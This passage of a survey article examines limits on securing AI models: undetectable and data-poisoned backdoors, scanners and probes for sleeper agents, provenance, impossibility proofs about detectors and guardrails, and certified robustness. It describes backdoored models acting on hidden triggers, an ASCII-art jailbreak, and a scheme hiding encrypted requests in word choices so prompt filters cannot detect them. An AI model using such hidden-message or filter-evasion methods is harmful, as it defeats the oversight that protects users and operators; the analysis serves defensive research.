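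The proof for readable models does not extend to LLMs, or to deep networks trained in the usual way, which updates every weight throughout. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept. The proof also doesn't imply that the backdoors people plant in practice are hard to find. But because such constructions exist, a clean scan cannot count as proof that a model is clean unless the scanner's makers can explain why an attacker couldn't use one.

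Nor can the bank count on further training to wash the backdoor out. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would affect the error. The 2022 paper shows how to rebuild any network, with a modest increase in size, so that a small change to any single weight affects nothing. Further training then leaves the network exactly as it was. (A bank that tried this might well find it suspicious.)

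### An attacker who controls only the data

The dishonest company ran the training itself. Many attackers can only slip examples into someone else's training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that these attackers cannot achieve the same secrecy if their trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of those examples.

If training on *m* labelled examples produces a model that responds only to triggers, the training procedure has learned the trigger rule from those examples. A defender who has the model and *m* labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install by training. Kaneko tested this on four LLMs of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret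 rule was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

This is reassuring only for a defender who already has examples of the trigger, either from an earlier incident or from testers who found it by chance. The theorem is about reconstructing a rule, and Kaneko says that detecting a backdoor is a separate problem. The theorem also does not cover attackers who tamper with the random numbers or write the weights directly.

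### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two other co-authors later took a different approach. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) compares it to washing one's hands, which removes any germs without anyone having to see them or know whether they are there.

The starting point is an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program *P* adds and subtracts numbers modulo *n* (wrapping around when it reaches *n*) but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add *x* and *y*, pick a random number *u*, have *P* compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then have it add the two results so that *u* cancels out. At least one of the three calls goes wrong at most about 45% of the time, so repeating this with fresh values of *u* and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if nobody knows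 which inputs *P* gets wrong.

The same idea works for a model if the relationship it is supposed to learn is close to linear. To get an answer for an input *x*\*, the defender runs the model on two random points on a line through *x*\*, and not on *x*\* itself, which the attacker may have prepared. The points are chosen so that each on its own is equally likely to fall anywhere in the input space. A backdoor can corrupt only a small share of that space without spoiling the model's measured accuracy, so the answers at both points are probably sound. The defender draws a straight line through the two answers, reads off its value at *x*\*, repeats the procedure several times and takes the median.

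This method draws points from the whole space of inputs, so it withstands an attack that defeats randomised smoothing, a better-known defence that averages a model's answers over small random changes to the input. Smoothing fails because an attacker who controls the training can make the model answer wrongly on every input near a chosen one.

The basic method needs a very accurate model to start with. To guarantee an answer within δ of the right one on every input, the model must be within δ/(20*n*) on most inputs, where *n* is now the number of input variables. With 100 variables, the model's error on most inputs must be 2,000 times smaller than the guaranteed error. Other versions cover relationships close to a polynomial, or close to certain functions of yes-or-no variables, including shallow decision trees.

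Goldwasser and colleagues make no security assumption about the model itself, and the defender can check its average accuracy with a random sample. They do assume that the true relationship has one of these simple forms. That may be reasonable for some pricing or scoring models, but nobody has identified such a form for the right reply to an email. The work does show that an undetectable backdoor need not be permanent, which the 2022 result had left open.

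### What working scanners find

People who download LLMs can use a scanner to look for the kinds of backdoor that researchers know how to plant, but they cannot directly use the impossibility proof or the removal method. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such scanner, which Microsoft announced in February 2026. It requires the model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect.

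Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and the scanner relies on this. It prompts the model with only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, under 510 different settings, and the model often reproduces those examples. The scanner collects strings that recur in the output and tries each one in front of ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to have three effects: the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the output becomes less varied, and the output differs from what the same question produces without the trigger. The scanner keeps the ten candidates that show these effects most strongly and checks whether any of them actually changes the model's behaviour. Fragments of a trigger often work, so the scanner doesn't have to recover all of it. In the smallest model tested, one of the trigger's five tokens set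 off the backdoor about half the time.

The test set had 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger produced a fixed sentence, and the scanner caught 36 of these models (88%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five. The scanner raised no false alarms, but with only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence, even assuming they were a random sample. A rate that high would be a serious nuisance on a site with millions of models.

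The researchers planted 45 of the 47 backdoors using the recipe from an earlier Anthropic study, so the detection rates apply to that recipe. Two other recent scanners did worse on these models than their developers had reported, and this one could likewise do worse on other models. Bullwinkel and colleagues state that their scanner offers no formal guarantee, focuses on fixed triggers, and might fail if an attacker trained the backdoor to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model, and recommends using it as one component of a defence.

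Triggers can be more complicated than a fixed phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that activate when someone fine-tunes the model (trains it further for a particular use), and others whose trigger is split across a conversation. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes test models whose backdoors activate only when one phrase appears in the developer's instructions and another in the user's message.

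An outside test suggests that the Microsoft scanner would have trouble with such triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates when a user seems obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples that the model produced without a prompt related to the subject, and it would not have set off the backdoor. The test did not run the complete scanner. It covered only the idea that backdoored models leak their triggers, and it used a simpler sampling method. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the scanner as a significant result that still "cannot certify a large frontier checkpoint".

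Another option is to wait for the attacker to use the trigger. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reports that simple detectors, which read a model's internal activity while it processes a prompt, could tell triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen triggered prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one.) Building the detectors required no knowledge of the trigger. But they can only raise an alarm once a triggered prompt arrives, so they are little help in clearing a model before use. The evidence also comes from models that Anthropic backdoored itself.

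### Where the model came from

Inspection cannot establish what is in the weights, so a buyer may want evidence of the model's provenance, meaning how it was made and by whom. The simplest evidence is a digital signature on the file, which works like the signatures in the undetectable backdoor. If the signature matches the developer's public key, nobody has swapped or altered the file since the developer signed it. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) also cites Cisco's Model Provenance Kit of April 2026, a tool for tracing the origin of models.

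A signature helps protect against a stranger who replaces a popular model with a doctored copy, but not against the signer. If the company that trained the bank's loan model had tampered with it, the company could still sign it, and the signature would be valid.

Stronger evidence would cover the training itself. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues discussed verifiable delegation, in which the trainer supplies a mathematical proof that it ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data. In their own backdoor, the planter who rigged the random draw would pass a check of the algorithm and the data, so the random numbers also have to come from the client, from several parties of whom at least one is honest, or with a proof that they were drawn properly. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training alone. It also helps only a client who knows exactly which training to order and is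 renting computers to run it. It doesn't help a bank that hires a company for its expertise, because there is no agreed algorithm to check against.

Even an honest developer with perfect records can pass on a backdoor. Much of an LLM's training text comes from the public internet, where anyone can publish a page. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research finding that the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as models grow, so a larger training set doesn't dilute the attack. An accurate provenance record for such a model could still list the poisoned pages among its sources.

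## Is there a proof that no detector can be complete?

The undetectable backdoor shows that some tampering can escape every efficient inspector. A detector is complete if it catches every attack, and a program that rejects everything does so. Several authors have made the broader claim that no detector could ever catch every attack, which is therefore false if taken literally. A proof of impossibility needs a second requirement, usually that the detector also lets harmless things through, and one of the best-known recent proofs has no such requirement.

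### A virus that consults its own detector

The oldest of these arguments is about computer viruses. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, supposed that someone had written a program *D* that examines any other program and always reports correctly whether it is a virus. An attacker could then write a program, CV, that includes a copy of *D* and does the following:

1. Run *D* on CV itself.
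2. If the result is "virus", carry on without infecting anything.
3. If the result is "not a virus", infect another program.

If *D* reports "virus", CV infects nothing, so it is not a virus and *D* is wrong. If *D* reports "not a virus", CV spreads, so it is a virus and *D* is wrong again. Therefore no such *D* can exist.

The argument needs a precise definition of a virus. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines it as a program that can alter other programs so that they contain a copy of it, which may differ from the original. The definition does not require harm. One of the paper's examples is a virus that asks the user's permission and then compresses files to save disk space. Under this definition, whether a program is a virus has a definite answer, whereas it is often unclear whether an email is an attack.

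If *D* reports that CV is a virus, it blocks a program that would have done nothing, so the user loses very little. Only the opposite mistake, reporting that CV is not a virus, is dangerous. Cohen's argument rules out a detector that is right about every program, but it allows one that misses no viruses and sometimes raises a false alarm. Cohen recognized this, and suggested that users might accept both false alarms and some missed viruses in exchange for catching many others.

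He also pointed out in 1984 that any particular virus can be caught. The virus in his example starts with the line 1234567, so the user can refuse to run any file that starts that way. This is signature detection, and its main weakness is that the attacker can then change the line, in this case to 123456.

Cohen argued that watching a program's behaviour doesn't solve the problem either. A compiler turns a programmer's text into a program that a computer can run. When it compiles a new version of itself, it counts as a virus under his definition, even though it is doing something legitimate. In 1987 he concluded that the only policy anyone could prove safe was isolation, in which users share nothing.

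### Rice's theorem, and why it does not single out machine learning

Cohen's result is closely related to a more general one that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem covers every yes-or-no question about what a program does, provided that the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, stresses that the theorem applies only to questions about behaviour. Whether a program's description has more than 100 states, for example, is a question about its text, and one can answer it by counting the states.

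The reason is the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose a procedure could tell whether any given program ever deletes a file. To find out whether a program *M* stops, one could write a new program that runs *M*, with *M*'s own file operations disabled, and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file exactly when *M* stops, so the procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same construction works with almost any other behaviour.

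Perfect detection was already impossible for ordinary software decades before anyone built an LLM, so this impossibility can't be what makes machine-learning systems harder to secure. Engineers manage despite it because they seldom need a procedure that works for every program. They need to check the one they are shipping, and they can write it to be easy to check. A parameterised query, for example, protects the database without anyone having to decide whether the visitor's text is malicious.

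An LLM is easier to deal with than a general program in one respect. It does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, so it always stops if the length of its reply is capped. The obstacles to certifying the email assistant are the number of possible emails and the lack of a specification, and neither comes from Rice's theorem.

Gumbau Mezquita goes much further. He argues that no one can ever certify that a system able to rewrite itself without limit will stay safe, because no algorithm can tell whether the next rewrite will preserve its safety. (He accepts that a fixed, finite system can be verified at a given moment, though this may be infeasible in practice.) This result again concerns an algorithm that must work for all such systems. The developers of one particular system could make it accept only rewrites that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such restrictions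 and counts them as sacrifices. That seems right, but it makes his conclusion less dramatic than it first sounds.

### Vassilev's proof about guardrails

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the agency and first author of its taxonomy of attacks, presented the proof in a December 2025 preprint, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025).

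The proof uses statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits", written *T*(*x*, *n*). A very short program can output a prompt that repeats the letter "a" a million times, but for a million letters picked at random, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the letters themselves.

1. A policy blocks infinitely many prompts. Someone who has a blocked prompt can put a harmless question about the weather in front of it, tell the model to ignore the question, and so get a longer prompt that the policy should block too.
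2. There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. So *T*(*x*, *n*) is true for infinitely many of the blocked prompts.
3. Suppose a checker could confirm every true statement of this kind when given the right proof. Then one could write a program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, from the shortest up, and outputs the first *x* for which the checker confirms *T*(*x*, *n*).
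4. This search program has a fixed part of, say, *c* bits, and it also has to contain the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. Its total length is about *c* + log₂ *n*. If *c* is 10,000 and *n* is a million, that comes to roughly 10,020 bits, far fewer than *n*.
5. A program shorter than *n* bits has now output *x*, although the checker confirmed that no such program exists. So for large *n*, there must be true statements *T*(*x*, *n*) that the checker cannot confirm.

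The argument centers on a theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It is a version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which established that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement of arithmetic. Vassilev credits both mathematicians and, immediately after stating the result, concludes that for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it.

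### Does the public claim follow?

The conclusion about adversarial prompts doesn't follow from the proof. The statement that the checker cannot confirm is about the length of programs, and a filter never has to settle it. For example, a message might ask for bomb-making instructions and then continue with a million random letters. Perhaps nobody will ever prove that no short program outputs this exact message, but a filter can still reject it because of its first sentence.

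Vassilev does mention a more relevant kind of statement, "*x* is an adversarial prompt that the policy deems unacceptable". A proof that some of these statements are true but impossible to confirm would bear directly on filters, but his proof is only about program length. He also takes *x* from the set of prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so by definition the prompts in the proof don't get through. Step 3 depends on this, because the search program has to identify which prompts are blocked.

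A filter that refuses everything has a single rule, so it is finite, and every step of the proof applies to it, yet no attack gets past it. An assistant that accepts only three fixed, harmless commands would be slightly more useful and just as hard to attack. Any valid proof that every set of guardrails has a prompt that defeats it would have to use the fact that guardrails must let a wide range of useful requests through, and Vassilev's proof doesn't.

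Real models accept prompts only up to a certain length, and the preprint has a separate theorem for them. Its proof splits into two cases. In the first, every blocked prompt has a program of *n* bits or fewer, so *T*(*x*, *n*) is false for every prompt. This case must arise once *n* is somewhat larger than the longest prompt, because a program can contain the prompt and print it. The preprint counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker never confirms the statement. But the theorem was supposed to establish that there is a true statement the checker cannot confirm, and a checker should not confirm a false one anyway. In the second case, *T*(*x*, *n*) is true for some prompt, and the argument is the same as before, with the same gap.

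If prompt length is limited, there are also only finitely many prompts, so a complete list of the harmful ones exists in principle, as long as there is a fact of the matter about which ones are harmful. Vassilev rightly says that nobody has the resources to go through them all, which is a strong practical reason to expect gaps but is unrelated to Gödel's work. The preprint also assumes that a policy has far fewer guardrails than there are potential attacks, but this does little to support the argument, since a single rule can block any number of prompts.

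Vassilev published the journal version in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, under the same title. The preprint's abstract described the result as an extension of Gödel's theorem. The journal abstract drops that description but still claims limits on how robust AI security can be. If the article contains a substantially different proof, these objections may not apply to it, although NIST's record of the article refers readers to the preprint. NIST's press release still presents the proof as an application of Gödel's logic, and *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (Help Net Security, 2026) repeated the claim without questioning it. No published reply, for or against, seems to have appeared by October 2026.

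The claim could easily be true of every useful filter for today's LLMs, even though this proof doesn't establish it. Vassilev's informal argument, that language is ambiguous, is more convincing. The request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief, and the filter receives the same words each time. Nasr and colleagues also broke most of the twelve defences they attacked. This is evidence about filters built so far, and even without a theorem it supports Vassilev's practical advice to keep looking for new attacks and updating the guardrails.

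### What a gatekeeper can confirm

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks a question that mathematics can answer more directly. An AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper decides whether each one may run. The gatekeeper can read the code and has no time limit. The policy forbids one operation, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. Every verdict needs a certificate, which here means finite evidence that a machine can check.

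If a program breaks the policy, the number of steps it takes to open the safe is a certificate of the violation, which anyone can check by running the program for that long. No method can supply a certificate for every program that complies. Consider a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture says that no such number exists. Nobody has proved this, though it has been checked for even numbers below 4 × 10¹⁸. The program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true, so a certificate of its safety would prove the conjecture. If the program instead runs an arbitrary computation and opens the safe when the computation finishes, deciding whether the program is safe amounts to solving the halting problem.

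Goodfellow and Papernot had found the same imbalance in testing. Pérez-Acle shows that, for programs in general, replacing tests with more sophisticated evidence doesn't remove the imbalance.

Some policies are even harder to check, because neither compliance nor violation can always be confirmed. One is a confidentiality rule that a program must publish the same output whichever of two secret values it receives. If it has published a line for one value and nothing yet for the other, it may be leaking the secret by staying silent, or it may just be slow. Another is the rule that a program must eventually answer every request. A program that has answered a thousand requests may ignore the next one, and it may still answer a request that has been waiting.

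Evidence can confirm a property of a program's visible behaviour only if a finite record of that behaviour permanently establishes it. "The program publishes a signed attestation before it acts" is such a property, because nothing the program does later can undo it. Pérez-Acle recommends phrasing policies this way where possible. It won't always be possible, because much of what people want from a secure system is that certain things never happen.

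He also shows that if a gatekeeper's rules never approve an unsafe program, they fail to approve some harmless program that is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the code that checks the rules. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety under the rules and opens the safe if it finds one. The rules cannot approve it, because it would then open the safe. So the search never succeeds and the safe stays closed. The program is closely related to Cohen's virus, and the gatekeeper again errs on the side of caution.

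#### With a time limit

Real computers can stop a program after a set number of steps *T*, which makes an exact verdict possible. The gatekeeper runs the program in isolation for *T* steps and sees whether it tries to open the safe. Reading the code cannot always give the same answer faster, because someone can write a program that runs the gatekeeper's own procedure on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict predicts. If the procedure finishes early enough for the program to act on the verdict within *T* steps, the verdict is wrong. A gatekeeper that is always right must therefore spend about as long on this program as it would take to run it, up to a constant factor on an ordinary model of a computer.

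Limiting a program's memory doesn't help much either. A program with *m* bits of memory can be in 2*ᵐ* different states, and a check that is always correct may take about that many steps. Even with 100 bits of memory, which is less than 13 bytes, the check could take about 10³⁰ steps.

#### Admitting only some safe programs

A gatekeeper can avoid these problems if it doesn't have to admit every safe program. Let *P* be the set of programs that comply with the policy, *O* the smaller set that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, and *A* the set it does admit. It does its job if

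*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*,

meaning that it admits everything it has to and nothing that breaks the policy. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can achieve this exactly when some set *A* between *O* and *P* has a membership test that always finishes. If users only need programs that load a number and return it, the gatekeeper can recognise those by their form and turn everything else away. It will refuse infinitely many safe programs, which may not bother anyone. Some gatekeepers in everyday use work on this principle, and a later section describes them.

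#### How often the problem arises

To see how often a limited test fails on ordinary programs, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. He ran each for a limited number of steps and compared the result with the program's true behaviour, leaving out programs whose behaviour he could not determine. Only 1.6% ever opened the safe. Among the longest programs, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none at any length.

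Longer tests did not eliminate the errors on confidentiality. Even at 4,096 steps, the test wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length. All of the wrongly rejected programs published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so whenever the test stopped, one run was ahead of the other.

The results were very different when the programs were written to cause trouble. Pérez-Acle set eight gatekeepers against programs designed to contradict them, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran each program for the full time was right every time, and the other seven were wrong every time. For security, this small experiment is more informative than the large one, because attackers don't pick programs at random. (Nor does a random string of instructions look much like the code that an LLM writes.)

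Pérez-Acle acknowledges that most of the ingredients are decades old. His theorems are about programs in a general-purpose language, and an email is not such a program. But "never send a message the user did not ask for" is a "never" rule, so if the email assistant writes and runs its own code, no gatekeeper could approve all the safe code in advance without also approving some unsafe code. A gatekeeper could still inspect each message when the code tries to send it.

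### A filter that is weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach a conclusion similar to Vassilev's with a sounder argument. Their proof uses cryptography, as did the earlier work on undetectable backdoors, which Shafi Goldwasser also co-authored. They imagine a company that uses a powerful LLM it doesn't trust and screens its prompts with a faster filter that needs less computing power. They prove that for some LLMs, a user can write harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from innocent ones. The theorem covers only filters that accept innocent prompts with high probability, so it excludes a filter that refuses everything.

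The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. A standard one asks for

*r* raised to the power 2*ᵗ*, modulo *n*,

where *n* is the product of two secret primes, and "modulo *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The only known way to get the answer without the primes is to square *r* again and again, *t* times in a row, and using more computers doesn't speed this up.

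A small example shows the shortcut for someone who knows the primes. Let *n* = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. Starting from 2, squaring ten times and keeping the remainder after division by 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, so the answer is 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can use the fact that the powers of 2 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps. They can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with its remainder after division by 60, which is 4, and compute 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, *n* is far too large for anyone to find the primes, and *t* is chosen so that the LLM can finish the squarings in the time it has but the filter can't.

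The attacker makes a puzzle, uses its answer as a key to encrypt a harmful request, and hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an ordinary-looking message. Suppose an innocent writer is equally likely to start with "Hi" or "Hello". The attacker writes "Hi" for a 0 and "Hello" for a 1, and encodes further bits in later word choices. To anyone without the key, the hidden bits look like coin tosses, so the message has the same statistics as one from a writer who chose at random. Ball and colleagues give a procedure that also works when some words are more likely than others and lets the reader recover the bits exactly.

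The LLM in the proof recovers the bits from the message, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot reliably distinguish these malicious messages from innocent ones. If it accepts 99% of innocent messages, it must also accept almost 99% of the malicious ones.

#### How far the result reaches

The LLM is the weakest point in applying the argument to today's systems. Ball and colleagues built it for the proof and admit that its behaviour may be contrived. No ordinary model treats a pattern of greetings as a command. They reply that flaws which once looked artificial have later caused real losses, and cite the loss of more than $60 million in a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a system for running financial contracts as code.

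Vassilev's preprint mentions a more realistic jailbreak similar to their attack, in which the user draws a forbidden word as a picture made of typed characters. The model recognizes the word but the guardrail doesn't. A cautious filter could block this jailbreak by refusing whatever it can't read, but that wouldn't stop the messages in the proof, which don't look strange to the filter.

The theorem also doesn't cover a filter with as much computing time as the LLM. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with such a filter would still need the untrusted model. One answer might be that judging a request is a different job from carrying it out, and a company could have good reasons to trust a system with only the first. If an attacker has tampered with the LLM so that it shares a secret key with them, the filter fails even if it runs for longer than the LLM, as long as its running time grows only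 polynomially. This attack resembles the backdoor that uses digital signatures.

A filter could check the LLM's reply instead. In the proof, the model ends up carrying out a harmful request, and an output filter may well stop the reply if it is plainly harmful. Ball and colleagues agree that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. As an example of harm that is harder to recognise, they give a business plan that saves money by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They also prove that in some settings no efficient output filter works, even one that runs for longer than the LLM. But in that proof the harm depends on the solution to a puzzle hidden in the text, which is an unusual way for a text to be harmful.

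Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. Their theorems support a slightly narrower claim, that no fast prompt filter can be guaranteed to work with every model. A guarantee for a particular model would have to draw on knowledge of how that model works. The vendor of a filter for the email assistant therefore cannot promise complete protection for every model the developer might use. The theorems don't show that a stranger's email can get past a good filter in front of an honestly trained model.

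None of the results in this table rules out a detector that catches every attack and pays for it by refusing some harmless requests.

| Result | What it assumes | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen, on viruses | A program can run the detector on itself | No detector is right about every program | Detectors that raise some false alarms; catching any particular virus |
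| Rice's theorem | A general-purpose programming language; a question about behaviour with both answers possible | No procedure answers the question correctly for every program | Proofs about a single program or a restricted language |
| Vassilev, preprint | A checker with fixed rules of proof; infinitely many blocked prompts | Some true statements about the shortest program for a prompt have no proof | Whether a harmful prompt gets past every useful set of guardrails |
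| Pérez-Acle | General-purpose programs; evidence that a machine can check | Compliance with a "never" rule cannot always be confirmed; with a time limit, a check that is always right costs about as much as running the program | Gatekeepers that admit only a checkable subset, or that step in while the program runs |
| Ball and colleagues, on prompt filters | Time-lock puzzles; a filter much faster than the model; varied innocent prompts that it must accept; a specially built model | Some harmful prompts look innocent to every such filter | Ordinary models; filters as powerful as the model; harm that is easy to see in the output |

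## Can a model's behaviour be proved within a stated bound?

None of those results prevents a proof about one particular model. Researchers usually try to prove that a model gives the same answer to every input within some distance of a chosen one, and they call that distance the certified radius. Verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, have become much faster since Goodfellow and Papernot wrote about them in 2017, but most of the distances they can handle are still small.

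"Distance" can be measured in several ways. Suppose an attacker changes two of the numbers that make up an image, one by 0.3 and the other by 0.4. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest single change, 0.4. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. A proof for one kind of distance doesn't automatically apply to the other.

### Carrying a range through a network

Bound propagation starts with a range of inputs and works out, layer by layer, what range of values each part of the network can produce. Take a tiny network with two inputs that answers "stop sign" whenever *y* is positive:

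*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + 1

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For the input *x*₁ = 2, *x*₂ = 1, the network computes *h*₁ = 3, *h*₂ = 1 and *y* = 3, so it classifies the input as "stop sign".

Now suppose an attacker can change each input by up to 0.5.

1. *x*₁ lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and *x*₂ between 0.5 and 1.5.
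2. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 2 and 4, and the difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ between 0 and 2.
3. Neither can be negative, so ReLU changes nothing. *h*₁ lies between 2 and 4, and *h*₂ between 0 and 2.
4. The smallest possible *y* is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, and the largest is 4 − 0 + 1 = 5.

Since *y* is always positive, the network outputs "stop sign" for every input in the range. The proof covers infinitely many inputs without testing any of them.

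If the attacker can change each input by up to 1, the same steps put *h*₁ between 1 and 5, *h*₂ between 0 and 3, and *y* between −1 and 6. The range for *y* includes negative numbers, so the method can't certify the answer, even though *y* never falls below 1. The bound of −1 is too low because it combines the smallest *h*₁, which requires *x*₁ = 1, with the largest *h*₂, which requires *x*₁ = 3, and *x*₁ can't have both values at once.

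A simple example of this problem is ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*), with *x* between 0 and 1. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two terms as unrelated numbers between 0 and 1 and returns the range from −1 to 1. Every layer can widen the range further in this way, and in a deep network the final range may be too wide to prove anything useful.

Better verifiers keep the bounds as formulas in the inputs, so that repeated terms can cancel. When the attacker can change each input by up to 0.5, *y* simplifies to (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 1 = 2*x*₂ + 1, which lies between 2 and 4. When the limit is 1, *x*₁ − *x*₂ may be negative, so the verifier considers two cases. If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, then *y* = 2*x*₂ + 1, which is at least 1. If *x*₁ is smaller, then *h*₂ = 0 and *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 1, which is at least 2. Since *y* is positive in both cases, the answer is certified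 after all.

Splitting into cases like this is called branch and bound. It can be slow, because each undecided ReLU may double the number of cases, so 50 of them could produce about 10¹⁵. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) points out that the exact problem is NP-complete, so most computer scientists expect no method to be fast on every network. Verifiers therefore work to a time limit and sometimes stop without an answer. Developers can also train a network so that its bounds stay tight, though this usually makes it less accurate.

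Mangal and colleagues prefer a cruder but much quicker method. Suppose the winning answer's lead over the runner-up can never change by more than *K* times the distance the input moves. Then a lead of Δ gives a certified radius of Δ/*K*. With a lead of 3 and *K* = 6, the radius is 0.5. The same *K* works for every input, so developers can calculate it once in advance. However, the standard form of attention, a central component of LLMs, has no such *K*.

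### Taking a vote among noisy copies

Randomised smoothing treats the model as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the best-known version in 2019 (not the Cohen who studied viruses). To classify an image, the defender makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ.

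If there are two possible answers and the winner's share of the votes is at least *p*, the certified ℓ2 radius is

*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction *p* of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2.33, and *R* is about 1.16.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose a flat boundary separates the inputs the model calls "stop sign" from the rest. If 99% of the noisy copies land on the "stop sign" side, the original image must be 2.33 standard deviations of the noise from the boundary. As an attacker moves the image towards the boundary, fewer copies are classified as "stop sign", but they remain the majority until the image reaches the boundary, where the copies split evenly. The radius is therefore the distance to the boundary. Real models have more complicated boundaries, but no boundary with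 the same *p* lets an attacker overturn the vote with a smaller change.

More noise doesn't always give a larger radius. Doubling σ to 1 would double *R* if *p* stayed the same, but *p* may fall because the noisier images are harder to classify. If *p* dropped to 0.8, *R* would be only 0.84.

Nobody can compute the exact share of votes, because there are infinitely many possible noisy copies. The defender instead uses a sample to put a statistical bound on *p* (the next section explains how). The step from *p* to *R* is a mathematical proof, but the certificate can still be wrong because the bound on *p* can be wrong. Mangal and colleagues note that entries on a public leaderboard normally need a confidence of at least 99.9%. Even then, up to one certificate in a thousand could have too large a radius.

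According to *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), the main advantage of smoothing is that it works with almost any model and the defender can spread the copies over as many machines as are available. It still takes a lot of computing. Mangal and colleagues say that researchers typically evaluate it on only 1% of the validation images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and that it takes too much computing to certify each answer while a system is in use.

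### How far the proofs reach now

An annual competition runs verifiers on the same problems, using computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the verifier has to prove the property or find an input that breaks it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) evaluated seven verifiers, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 13. α,β-CROWN, a bound-propagation program, won again in 2026. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

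Verifiers do best on small networks with few inputs. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. The original attempts to verify them took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The property being checked held in 139 problems and failed in 47.

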